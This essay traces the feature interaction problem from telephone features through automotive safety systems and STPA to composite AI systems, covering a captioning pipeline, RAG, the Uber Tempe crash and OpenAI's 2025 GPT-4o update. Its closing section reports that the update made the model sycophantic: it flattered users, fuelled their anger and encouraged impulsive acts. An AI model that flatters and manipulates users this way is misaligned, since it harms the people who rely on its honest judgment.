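# The Feature Interaction Problem as a Model for Hazards in AI Systems

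## Telephone features that worked alone and failed together

In software engineering, the feature interaction problem occurs when functions that each work correctly alone cause a failure when they run in the same system. The usual example is a telephone line with both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Call waiting plays a tone to someone who is already talking, so that she can pick up a second call. Call forwarding on busy sends that second call to another number. Suppose a customer has both features, neither has a bug, and a call comes in while she is on the phone. If the network forwards the call, she never hears the tone. If it plays the tone, the call does not go to the number she chose. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, a review of the field's first decade, note that the customer's expectations are not met either way.

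Developers of email, cars and home automation later ran into the same problem. People who build AI systems now combine parts in a similar way, by connecting separately trained models or giving a language model a set of tools. The telephone network has the longest record of what can go wrong and what engineers were able to do about it.

A feature here is a piece of functionality added to a software system, not an input variable of a model, as in machine learning. Different developers usually write the features at different times and test each one in isolation. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, by the AT&T researcher Pamela Zave (1999), describes the whole system as a sum, B + F1 + F2 + F3 + ..., where B is the basic service and each F is a feature. Composition, represented by the plus signs, is the rule or mechanism that joins the parts. A specification states what a part must do, so that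 an observer can judge whether its behaviour is right or wrong, and each demand in the specification is a requirement. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes how another behaves because both are present.

Telephone features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches. The industry recognised interactions as an important problem from the early 1980s, according to Zave's *About Feature Interaction*, or at the end of that decade, according to Bredereke's *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002). The name dates from 1989, when T. F. Bowen and colleagues published a conference paper on the "feature interaction problem". They worked at Bellcore, the laboratory that the regional American telephone companies shared after the break-up of AT&T. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network*, from Bell Labs in the same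 year, describes engineers going through the existing features one by one to decide how a new one should behave beside each. For instance, automatic callback must not start when the busy party has call waiting, unless another caller is already waiting. Zave, at AT&T Bell Labs, showed in *Feature interactions and formal specifications in telecommunications* (1993) that known techniques of formal specification could eliminate many interactions. The Feature Interaction Workshops, which brought companies and universities together, began in 1992, and six had been held by 2002.

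### A formal test and its limits

Du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, gives the test in a form that many researchers share. Let N be the plain telephone network, F1 to Fn the features, and P1 to Pn the requirement that belongs to each. The sign ⊕ stands for composition, ⊨ for "satisfies" and ∧ for "and". There is an interaction when both of these lines hold:

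N ⊕ Fi ⊨ Pi, for every i from 1 to n

N ⊕ F1 ⊕ … ⊕ Fn ⊭ P1 ∧ … ∧ Pn

Each feature meets its own requirement when it is added to the network alone, but the network with all the features violates at least one of those requirements.

Calder and colleagues describe a case with three telephone customers. A uses originating call screening to bar outgoing calls to C, and B forwards calls to C when busy. Screening should guarantee P1, that no call from A reaches C. Forwarding should guarantee P2, that every call to B goes to C while B is busy. With screening alone, the network blocks A's calls to C, and A hears the busy tone when calling B while B is busy, so P1 holds. With forwarding alone, A's call to the busy B goes through to C, so P2 holds. With both features installed, if A calls B while B is busy, connecting the call to C violates P1 and blocking it violates P2. The network has to do one or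 the other, so P1 and P2 cannot both hold, however well the programmers wrote the code.

The result depends on how P1 is worded. If P1 said "the network refuses the call when A dials C", the test would find no conflict, because A dialled B. Both requirements would hold, yet A would still be talking to C. Bredereke traces the conflict to this ambiguity, since forwarding changes what "the called user" means while screening still relies on the older meaning. Swapping the order of the two features doesn't fix the conflict. If screening runs first, a teenager can reach a barred number by forwarding his own line to it and then dialling himself. If forwarding runs first, and a customer who has barred long-distance calls forwards his line to a friend in a neighbouring town during a visit, the network blocks every incoming call. Bredereke's remedy is to define forwarding first and then rewrite every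 feature that mentions a called user in terms of it.

Some failures occur even when both features meet their own requirements. Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction*, describe one that Robert Hall found in email. A member of a mailing group goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply. When somebody writes to the group, the automatic reply goes to the group address, which distributes it to all members, including the one on holiday. That member's mailbox replies again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. The autoresponder has answered its mail and the group address has distributed its mail, so P1 ∧ P2 is true throughout. Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that engineers must also check the combination against a third requirement that belongs to neither feature. This is sound advice, but engineers can follow it only once somebody has thought of the third requirement.

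Researchers are still discussing what counts as a feature interaction. Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in Thomas Thüm's talk *WIFI* (short for "What is a Feature Interaction?"), start from a 2013 textbook that defines an interaction as emergent behaviour that "cannot be easily deduced from the behaviors associated with the individual features". They then consider borderline cases. One program fails to compile only when two optional features are both absent, which they count as an interaction. Another compiles with two features switched on but fails its test, which they attribute to a defect in the base program rather than an interaction. The core idea has been stable since the 1990s, but whether behaviour can be "easily deduced" depends on who is deducing it, and the result of the formal test depends on who wrote the requirements.

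One of their examples involves two smartphone apps and no telephone company. Thüm had used Skype for years and had carefully tested a baby-monitor app for months. The monitor worked by placing an ordinary phone call. After an automatic update, Skype displayed a prompt before every call asking whether to place it through Skype, and because the monitor's phone was unattended, nobody could answer the prompt. The slide lists three questions: which of 3.5 million Android apps interact, where to document the interactions, and who is to blame.

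### Causes, and interactions that engineers want

Zave lists eight common causes:

- One feature makes an exception to a more general one.
- The people on a call have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them.
- Several treatments exist for the same condition, such as a busy line.
- One feature fills a role that another feature refers to.
- Engineers stretch a protocol for two parties to cover more.
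- A feature rests on an assumption about technology, and the technology changes.
- Features compete for a shared resource, such as the voice channel to a user.
- One signal has more than one meaning.

The "flash", a short press on the hook that normally ends a call, illustrates the last of these. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) describes how two features use it. In three-way calling, Nancy is talking to Greg and flashes to put him on hold and get a dial tone. She dials John and flashes again to join all three. A third flash drops John. In call waiting, Nancy is talking to Greg when John calls. A flash connects her to John, and each later flash switches between the two. If Nancy has both features and John calls while she is talking to Greg, she might want to switch to John or add him to the conversation, but the telephone has only one signal for both. The network usually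 resolved the conflict by disabling one feature while the other was active, a rule that customers had to memorize.

Signals in the other direction had the same problem. Griffeth's phone used to ring after she hung up, and when she answered she heard her voice-mail menu. She had pressed the hook too briefly when exiting voice mail, so the switch registered a flash and put voice mail on hold instead of ending the call.

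Newer technology does little to remove these interactions. Zave thought that internet telephony, with its richer signals, would reduce only the overloading of signals, and that the other causes would create problems in new ways. For instance, call waiting interrupted every channel of the held call, which made sense while all calls were voice calls. Once customers had videophones, an incoming voice call needlessly cut off the picture too.

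Zave also insists that some interactions are wanted, a point most of the literature passes over. Suppose a line has several treatments for a busy signal, each with a condition and a priority, and the composition rule applies only the highest-priority treatment whose condition holds. When voice mail outranks forwarding and both conditions are true, forwarding does nothing, although its stand-alone description requires it to act. The designers intended this interaction. The rule also saves work, because without it anyone who added a higher-priority treatment with condition E2 would have to change the older treatment's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2". A rule of this kind, which decides what happens when two features require different actions, is called a resolution. The conflict in the opening example of the busy line is easy to resolve, provided that someone has noticed it and knows which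 feature the customer would prefer.

### How many interactions there are

Griffeth counted interactions among eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency number. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had at least one interaction that engineers already knew about and had written rules for in the specifications. Some pairs had more than one, so the total was 37.

Email features have the same problem. In a 2005 study, Hall examined ten common ones, including filters, automatic replies and security functions, and listed 27 interactions. When he worked out the most natural repairs, he found that nine of the ten features needed revision after they were combined. This is worse than the number of interactions, because it means developers could not have finished those nine features before knowing which others would be present.

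The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Telephone switches had hundreds of features, and 300 features form 44,850 pairs, not counting larger groups. Calder and colleagues judged that manual inspection and simple testing were both inadequate for this many combinations.

A 1998 contest tested the automated tools on a common set of features. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), the organisers published ten features in February, collected the results in July, then released two more features and gave contestants about two weeks to analyse them. Six contestants submitted entries, and du Bousquet's team in Grenoble won the award for best tool.

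The team built an executable model of a network with four users. One program simulated the users by lifting the receiver, dialling, flashing and hanging up at random. It chose only physically possible actions, so no user could hang up twice in a row. A second program, the oracle, checked every step and reported any violation of a requirement. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, with around a million test cases for each.

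The team found 83 interactions, but by the contest committee's list, 14 of these were invalid and 19 others had been missed. Du Bousquet attributes both kinds of error mainly to requirements. For example, the Teen Line feature restricts outgoing calls during homework hours. The team inferred that the subscriber should pay for no calls in those hours, so it reported an interaction when call forwarding ran up a charge, but the committee had never intended that requirement. The team missed some interactions because it lacked a requirement. Hanging up ends a call under most features, but it may not under call waiting, because another caller can still be on the line. None of the informal descriptions defined the end of a call, since everybody knew what it was. The team therefore wrote no requirement about it, and the oracle had nothing to check, however many test cases were run.

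A count of interactions also depends on how the features are composed. The team tried one rule that gave one feature priority and another that merged the outputs of both and flagged any clash. Suppose a customer has calling number delivery, which displays the caller's number, and forwards her calls to a friend who has it too. The caller's number then appears on her own phone, where nobody is answering, but not on the friend's. When forwarding had priority, it masked the display on her own phone, so the results omitted this error, which the merging rule exposed.

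Du Bousquet then turned to a model checker, a program that tries to explore every state a system can reach and so, unlike testing, can prove that a failure is impossible. It built models for only 8 of 12 pairs of features and ran out of memory or time on the rest. Testing had found 12 interactions in those pairs, and the model checker confirmed six of them. It also once proved a false requirement because the team had constrained the simulated users too tightly. Computers have much more memory now than in 1999, but more memory would not have prevented that mistake.

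### Three remedies

Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, sorted the remedies into avoidance, detection and resolution, and judged each to be only a partial solution. Nearly a decade later, Calder and colleagues reviewed the literature again and were little more optimistic.

Detection at design time means searching for conflicts before anyone installs the features. *Feature specification and automated conflict detection* (2003) reports one of the better results. Its tool, FIX, took specifications from Bellcore's standards, written in a logic for statements about time, and checked whether any two contradicted each other. In a few hours of processing, it found most of the known interactions and some new ones. Across the field, Calder and colleagues found that formal methods had not yet delivered "any clear advances". Most case studies were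 small and aimed at known interactions. They credited the formal work, however, with explaining why the problem is hard. A new feature can cancel an old conclusion, which a new premise never does in ordinary logic. For example, "a caller to a busy line hears the busy tone" is true until someone installs forwarding. Many researchers had settled for filtering, in which a program discards the unlikely combinations and people analyse the rest.

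An architecture can instead constrain how features interact. In Distributed Feature Composition, which Michael Jackson and Zave published in 1998, a call passes through a chain of boxes, each running a feature or part of one. A box can pass a signal on, absorb it, or place an onward call. No box refers to its neighbours, so developers can add one without rewriting the others, and the order of the boxes determines which feature acts first. Zave describes a customer who blocks an unwelcome caller, but voice mail picks up the unanswered call and invites a message. If the blocking box comes before the voice-mail box, the call ends before it reaches voice mail. But someone still has to choose the order, and Bredereke's example of the teenager shows that for some pairs neither order works. Calder and colleagues thought there was too little published evidence to draw strong conclusions about engineering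 approaches of this sort, although Jackson and Zave's was among the few supported by an industrial-scale study. Zave and colleagues later used Distributed Feature Composition to manage the interactions in an internet telephone service.

Run-time resolution handles conflicts between features when they occur. In one design, a program called a feature manager watches the messages in the network, assumes an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event, and picks a winner by a fixed precedence. In another, software agents acting for the features exchange proposals until they reach an outcome acceptable to all. Calder and colleagues thought run-time resolution had the most promise, because deregulation was filling the networks with features from competing companies that kept their designs private, so the features might first run together on a live call. But they also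 found that it had been the least successful approach. A manager that sees only messages has little information to work with, and few systems had been used outside the laboratory. Many designs simply ended the call, which the reviewers defended because a single call is very cheap. That reasoning works for telephones, but other systems need a different safe default, such as the lowest of the speeds that a car's features request, and some may not have one.

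Calder and colleagues thought engineers understood the problem so much better than before that "we have failed thus far", the pessimistic answer to whether it had been solved, was too simple. They also warned against trusting common interfaces to prevent future interactions. A standard message format fixes the form of the messages between components but not what each component will do with them. Preventing interactions would require specifications of meaning, which are complex and hard to write. Calder and colleagues wanted to establish who is responsible for fixing clashes between features from several companies before anyone designed another technical remedy.

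## Car features and accidents in which no part fails

Ending a call settles a conflict between telephone features with little harm, but a moving car has no equivalent. Its features share the brakes, the engine and the steering, so a wrong outcome can injure people. The 2010 Toyota Prius had both ordinary hydraulic brakes and regenerative brakes, which turned some of the car's kinetic energy into electricity for the batteries. Its anti-lock system was meant to keep the car steerable in a panic stop. On rough or slippery roads, the braking force dropped after the anti-lock system came on, and the car took longer to stop. *Feature Interactions* (Atlee, 2011), a keynote talk that draws on the records of the American road-safety agency, lists 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

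Developers catch most conflicts before a car goes on sale. In a popular example from the literature, a thief kicks a parked car to trigger the accident-response system, which unlocks the doors after a crash. Atlee notes that this doesn't work in practice because the developers anticipated it. Drivers have to avoid other conflicts themselves. When wheels slip on a wet road, cruise control can raise the engine power to hold the set speed, and the driver feels the car surge. The remedy was to advise drivers not to use cruise control on slippery roads, much as telephone customers had to memorize what a flash would do.

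### Conflicts without a message

Telephone features interact inside the network, where engineers can watch the signals. In *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008) point out that car features usually run at the same time, often on separate hardware, without communicating directly. They affect each other through the car. When one feature applies the brakes, the car slows, the sensors measure the new speed, and every feature that depends on speed reacts. A run-time manager that looks for two features handling the same message would miss this interaction.

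The same thing happens in houses. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a house in which separate programs control a heater, a ceiling fan and a window opener. Warm air from the heater moves past the fan and out of the window, so nobody can specify the heater's effect on the room temperature without knowing the layout of the house and what the other two devices are doing. The paper quotes Michael Jackson, the co-inventor of Distributed Feature Composition, as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality".

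In other respects cars are easier than telephones. The manufacturer fixes the set of features before the sale, and only one copy of each runs in a car, whereas several people on one call may all have call waiting. A car also has only 10 to 20 actuators, the devices that carry out commands, such as the brakes and the throttle. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues used this small number of actuators to define a conflict once for all features, without reading any feature's requirements. Two features conflict if they send sufficiently different commands to the same actuator, or if they send strong commands to two actuators that work against each other. An expert decides which actuators oppose each other and how strong the commands to them must be to count as a conflict.

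The commands need not be simultaneous, because brakes and engines take time to respond. If X is the new command to an actuator and X′ the last one it received, a conflict over time occurs when

|X − X′| > v and t − t′ < d

where t and t′ are the times of the two commands, v is the largest harmless difference and d is the time within which the commands count as clashing. Atlee raises the obvious difficulty, which is how long d should be. If cruise control accelerates the car and collision avoidance brakes a moment later, somebody has to say at what delay this stops being a conflict and becomes normal driving.

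### Cruise control against collision avoidance

Suppose a driver sets cruise control to 100 km/h while travelling at 80, and the car ahead stops. Cruise control opens the throttle to reach the set speed. Collision avoidance detects the obstacle and brakes hard. Both features do what their designers required. As the brakes slow the car, cruise control measures a larger shortfall and, unless something switches it off, opens the throttle further.

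Juarez Dominguez (2012), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, her doctoral thesis, looked for this conflict with a model checker. She designed seven features herself, since manufacturers keep theirs private, and gave the program a rule for it to refute:

always ¬(throttle command from cruise control > 30 ∧ brake command from collision avoidance > 40)

The numbers are thresholds on the models' own scales. The program found sequences of events that violate the rule. In the first ones it reported, each feature needed only three steps to reach the conflict, with cruise control in its accelerating state and collision avoidance in its braking state. The combined model of these two features had more than 100 billion reachable states. After more than nine days of computing, the program had listed 15 distinct ways to reach the conflict, and the list was still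 incomplete.

She checked 27 pairings of features for clashes between opposing actuators and found them in four. Three of the four involved cruise control, which clashed with collision avoidance, a lane-keeping feature, and a feature that pulls over for emergency vehicles. The result shows that these conflicts are possible in her designs, but not how often they would happen on a road. She placed no limits on what the sensors might report, so some of the sequences that lead to a clash may be physically impossible, such as an imminent collision that becomes a mild threat one step later. The check also finds only clashes between actuators that the expert listed as opposed. Even so, it is a large improvement on the practice she observed at General Motors, where specialists met and listed the combinations they thought might be dangerous.

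### How much the developers knew

Such meetings work only if the specialists know which features affect each other. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, tested this at BMW on a future sports utility vehicle that was in a late stage of development and had already been through several design reviews. They studied the 94 features for driving dynamics and driver assistance. A network of 325 small functions implemented these features, and many functions served several features. They counted a dependency whenever a function belonging to one feature sent data to a function belonging to another.

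The researchers found 1,451 dependencies between features, and only nine features had none. One feature depended on 48 others, and one influenced 53, more than half of the features in the system. In an earlier study of a truck with 55 features, at least 69% of the features were connected to another feature.

Vogelsang and Fuhrmann then interviewed four BMW experts, one each for the car's lateral, longitudinal and vertical dynamics and one for driver assistance. They showed each expert a sample of dependencies from that person's own area. The experts had not known about 58% of them. They could explain most of these after looking at the signals involved, but they could not explain the rest, which made up 10% of the whole sample. Four people is a small group, and the paper gives the size of the sample as 89 in one place and 100 in another. The main finding is still hard to dismiss, because the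 experts were responsible for the features.

Engineers intend many dependencies, and a dependency is not in itself a fault. One expert explained that nobody writes down dependencies between features that are known to work together. Other dependencies arose because a developer reused an existing function without checking which features already relied on it. The researchers acknowledge that the count leaves out every connection that runs through the physical car. It would therefore have missed a conflict like the one between cruise control and collision avoidance if the two features exchanged no data.

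### One rule for each shared variable

If developers cannot list the interactions, they might still decide in advance how to resolve them. The simplest way is to rank the features, but a ranking can fail even with only two features. Juarez Dominguez considers collision avoidance and the emergency-vehicle feature, which both use the brakes. Ranking collision avoidance first seems right because it brakes hard to prevent a crash, but this can leave the car in an unsafe situation. Collision avoidance sometimes brakes only gently while the emergency-vehicle feature needs medium force to pull over, and under this ranking the car applies the weaker braking.

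*Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) instead attaches the rule to the variable being controlled, such as acceleration or steering. All features read the sensors and issue their commands in parallel. The system groups the commands by variable and passes each group to a small program called a resolver, which calculates one value. The resolver needs no information about which features sent the commands, so developers can add a feature without revising the rules. Among 24 car features, only six variables received commands from more than one feature, so six resolvers were enough.

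For acceleration, the resolver ranks the driver's commands first, then those of safety features, then all others. It takes the lowest value from the highest-ranked group that has any commands. Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of +1 m/s², a speed limiter requests −0.5, and a feature that keeps the distance to the car ahead requests −2. The last two are safety features, so they outrank cruise control, and the resolver takes the lower of their values, −2, which slows the car down. If the driver presses the accelerator for +1.5, the resolver takes +1.5.

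Other variables need different rules. The steering resolver takes an average, and the warning-chime resolver picks the most urgent sound. The brake-pressure resolver ranks safety features above the driver and takes the highest value, or the average if the car is swaying.

The lowest acceleration is not always the safest. On the 2003 Toyota Sequoia, the software miscalculated the steering angle at low speeds and wrongly registered that the car was not going where the driver was steering. The stability features then cut the throttle and could apply one or more brakes, without lighting the brake lights. Atlee's talk mentions no crashes, but following traffic nearly hit some of the cars, and oncoming traffic nearly hit others as they crossed its path. Because the problem began with a miscalculation, this was not purely a case of two sound features conflicting. But a resolver that received those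 commands would have chosen the same dangerous value, because it ranks commands by class and size and has no information about traffic behind the car.

The driver might not have been able to escape by pressing the accelerator either. Under Bocovich and Atlee's rules, the acceleration resolver would follow the driver's input while the brake resolver followed the stability features' requests. Each variable would have a single, conflict-free value, but the engine would be working against the brakes. The earlier conflict between opposing actuators would recur, this time between resolvers instead of features. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that brake pressure affects acceleration and that their method ignores such links. It also ignores timing, so anti-lock brakes and cruise control could make the car shudder by taking turns. Their study showed that engineers can write such rules, and they say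 that whether the rules were right did not matter for their purpose. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee later extended the method to linked variables and smoother changes over time in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (2017), and tried it on 15 features in a driving simulator.

When two features conflict, ignoring either one could be dangerous. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one feature that steers around an obstacle and another that keeps the car in its lane. Averaging the two might steer the car into the obstacle. The paper proposes relaxing both features' requirements just enough to make them compatible. Its main example is a drone carrying a donated organ. One feature lands the drone when its battery falls below 10%, and another flies it fast enough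 to deliver the organ in time. If wind drains the battery, the software could lower the landing threshold to 8% and also reduce the speed, so that the organ still arrives, but late. In simulated flights, this resolved the conflicts while both features still met their weakened requirements. However, it makes the drone more likely to run out of power, and someone has to decide beforehand how much of that risk is acceptable.

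### Leveson's account of accidents

All these methods start from features and look for clashes, while Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from accidents. Traditional safety analysis assumes that an accident begins when something breaks. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, for instance, works out what happens if each part fails, one at a time. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues observe that this doesn't help with feature interactions, since no feature has failed. Leveson uses the term "component-interaction accident" for an accident in which each part did what it was required to do and the combination caused the loss.

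One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was supposed to descend on its engines and shut them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory could not recover the wreck, but it identified a probable cause. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the jolt could produce a brief signal that looked like a touchdown. The software stored this signal, and when it began checking for touchdown about 40 metres up, it shut off the engines and the lander fell the rest of the way. In her reading, neither the legs nor the software failed. The legs unfolded as designed, and the software stopped the engines on a touchdown signal, as its requirements said. The designers had not allowed for the effect of the unfolding legs on the software.

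If those were the only two requirements, this lander would pass the formal test for a feature interaction, because it meets both. As with the email loop, an engineer needs to add another requirement, in this case that the engines keep running until the lander is on the ground.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's method for finding such requirements is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the handbook she wrote with John Thomas, which attributes accidents both to failed parts and to "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed".

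The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as death or property damage, and on the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. For a car, one hazard is being too close to another vehicle to stop in time. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram that shows each controller, what it commands, and what information it gets back. The driver, cruise control and collision avoidance would all appear in it as controllers of the same car.

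In the third step they take every command in the diagram and look for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. STPA calls these unsafe control actions and recognises four kinds. For the braking command of collision avoidance, they might be:

- **Not given:** there is a stopped car ahead, and the feature does not brake.
- **Given when it is unsafe:** the road ahead is clear, and the car brakes in front of following traffic.
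- **Mistimed:** the feature brakes only when the remaining distance is too short.
- **Wrong duration:** the feature releases the brakes while cruise control still holds the throttle open, and the car surges forward.

In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. A controller may issue an unsafe command because its information is wrong, as on the Sequoia, where the stability features acted on a false steering angle. Or the command may be right but the car may not carry it out properly, as when a Prius driver pressed the brake pedal on a slippery road and got too little braking. The analysts turn each scenario into a design requirement, which they can trace back to the loss it is meant to prevent.

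### What each approach finds

An analyst who searches for interactions will find many that do no harm. Atlee's examples include an unplanned but acceptable interaction between caller ID and call screening, and an intended one in which a child lock disables a car's power windows. An analyst who starts from losses would spend little time on either.

Hazards can also arise without a clash between features. Bredereke, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, discusses the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The autopilot could control a descent by vertical speed or by flight path angle. The pilots, probably overloaded by a late change of course, confused the two settings, and the aircraft descended far too steeply. STPA covers such misunderstandings of automation because it treats people as controllers who need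 correct information. Bredereke found the same sort of confusion in 8 of 22 standard examples of telephone feature interactions, so mode confusion and feature interaction overlap.

The workload also differs. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each command, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each action. By this arithmetic, the total grows in proportion to the number of commands, not exponentially as they warn, and more slowly than the number of feature pairs. But analysts still have to consider some combinations of features, because whether braking is unsafe depends on what the other features are doing at the time, and they have to think of those situations themselves. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, call the procedure "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious", and many engineers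 now have language models draft the lists for people to check.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA finds more causes of accidents than the older methods, especially causes that involve software, and takes less time and money. They developed the method, so their report is weaker evidence than an independent trial. The claim about software is plausible, since a method that examines only failed parts will overlook accidents in which no part fails. We can infer less from their report about how STPA compares with a model checker, which needs a finished design and can find only the conflicts that somebody has defined. STPA can begin when the design is still a sketch, and it can reveal a requirement that nobody had written down. But it isn't guaranteed to be complete, and its results depend on the diagram. If the BMW experts had drawn their diagram from memory, it could have lacked more than half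 of the dependencies in the sample.

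## AI systems assembled from separately built parts

Programmers write a telephone or car feature to meet a requirement, even a badly worded one. Developers of machine-learning systems train many of the parts on examples and measure how often each part gives an acceptable answer. They then join these parts to one another or to ordinary software to make a composite AI system. A failure in such a system counts as a feature interaction only if each part was correct on its own, which is hard to tell in the best-documented cases.

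### Three models that wrote a caption

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs using three models in sequence. The visual detector scored words from a 1,000-word vocabulary by how well each fitted the photograph. The language model, which had no access to the photograph, turned the words into 500 likely sentences. The reranker compared the sentences with the photograph and picked the best match.

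For a photograph with no blender in it, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had wrongly listed a blender, though with a low score of 0.57. The language model built an odd sentence around the word and ranked it only 108th of 500 sentences. The reranker put that sentence first despite the low score. All three models contributed to the error, but it isn't a feature interaction in the telephone sense, because each part did its own job badly.

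A closer example is another photograph, of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The system captioned it "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer" because the detector had listed a computer that wasn't there. When the researchers corrected the list to match what a perfect detector would report, the caption got worse, describing "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model was trained to produce likely sentences, and in ordinary captions people wear glasses and teddy bears do not, so it added a person.

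To find out how often this mattered, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each model's output by hand for 1,000 photographs. The researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the captions.

| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

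Improving the reranker helped most, though the system's designers had expected the detector to be the best part to improve. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting everything gained 29.1, so on average the corrections combined almost additively. The harm appears only in particular cases. For instance, correcting the detector's verbs alone lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

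These figures describe a system from 2015. General vision-language models now write captions, and *CapArena* (2025) found that the leading ones matched or surpassed human captions. According to *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026), developers either train the visual and language parts together or connect two finished models through a small trained adapter. Errors similar to the teddy-bear one still occur. *CounterCount* (2026) cites a series of studies in which a model's expectations from language override what the image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested for this by asking models to count the legs in pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as five-legged dogs.

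Developers still assemble separate parts in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search component finds documents and a language model answers from them. In *RAGExplorer* (2026), an expert compared two small search models with much larger versions of the same models, expecting the larger ones to do better. Accuracy was 59% with the small models and 55% with the large ones. One comparison proves little, but *The Distracting Effect* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. The irrelevant passages that a strong search component returns tend to be closely related to the question, so they mislead the language model more than obviously irrelevant ones would.

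### The brakes that Uber switched off

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains why in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

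Volvo and Uber had foreseen two conflicts between their systems. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo therefore let Uber design the car so that Volvo's driver-assistance features shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. Telephone companies had resolved the conflict over the flash in much the same way, but the features disabled in Tempe were a safeguard.

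Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each new label it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could cause a needless violent stop. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and the software was designed not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

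Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, ran a similar car at a moving dummy on a closed course, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that the standard equipment might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

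Whether each part was correct depends on the standard. Uber's software reported no faults and followed its written design throughout. But that design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them. The software therefore failed a requirement that pedestrians would have wanted. The two braking systems did not clash that night, since only one was running, but the way the companies had resolved their interaction contributed indirectly to the crash.

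Switching off Volvo's automatic braking was only one of several factors in the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Switching off Volvo's system would have mattered less if Uber had replaced its full capabilities or had a reliable second safeguard.

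By December 2018, Uber had adopted a better resolution that kept Volvo's features on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. A priority rule alone would not have been enough, because the radars would still have interfered with each other.

### Training changes that looked good separately

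Engineers in Tempe could separate the two systems again. OpenAI did not have that option in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

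The parts in this case were changes to the training process. OpenAI's developers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one updated model. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

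During reinforcement learning, developers score the model's answers on several measures, such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

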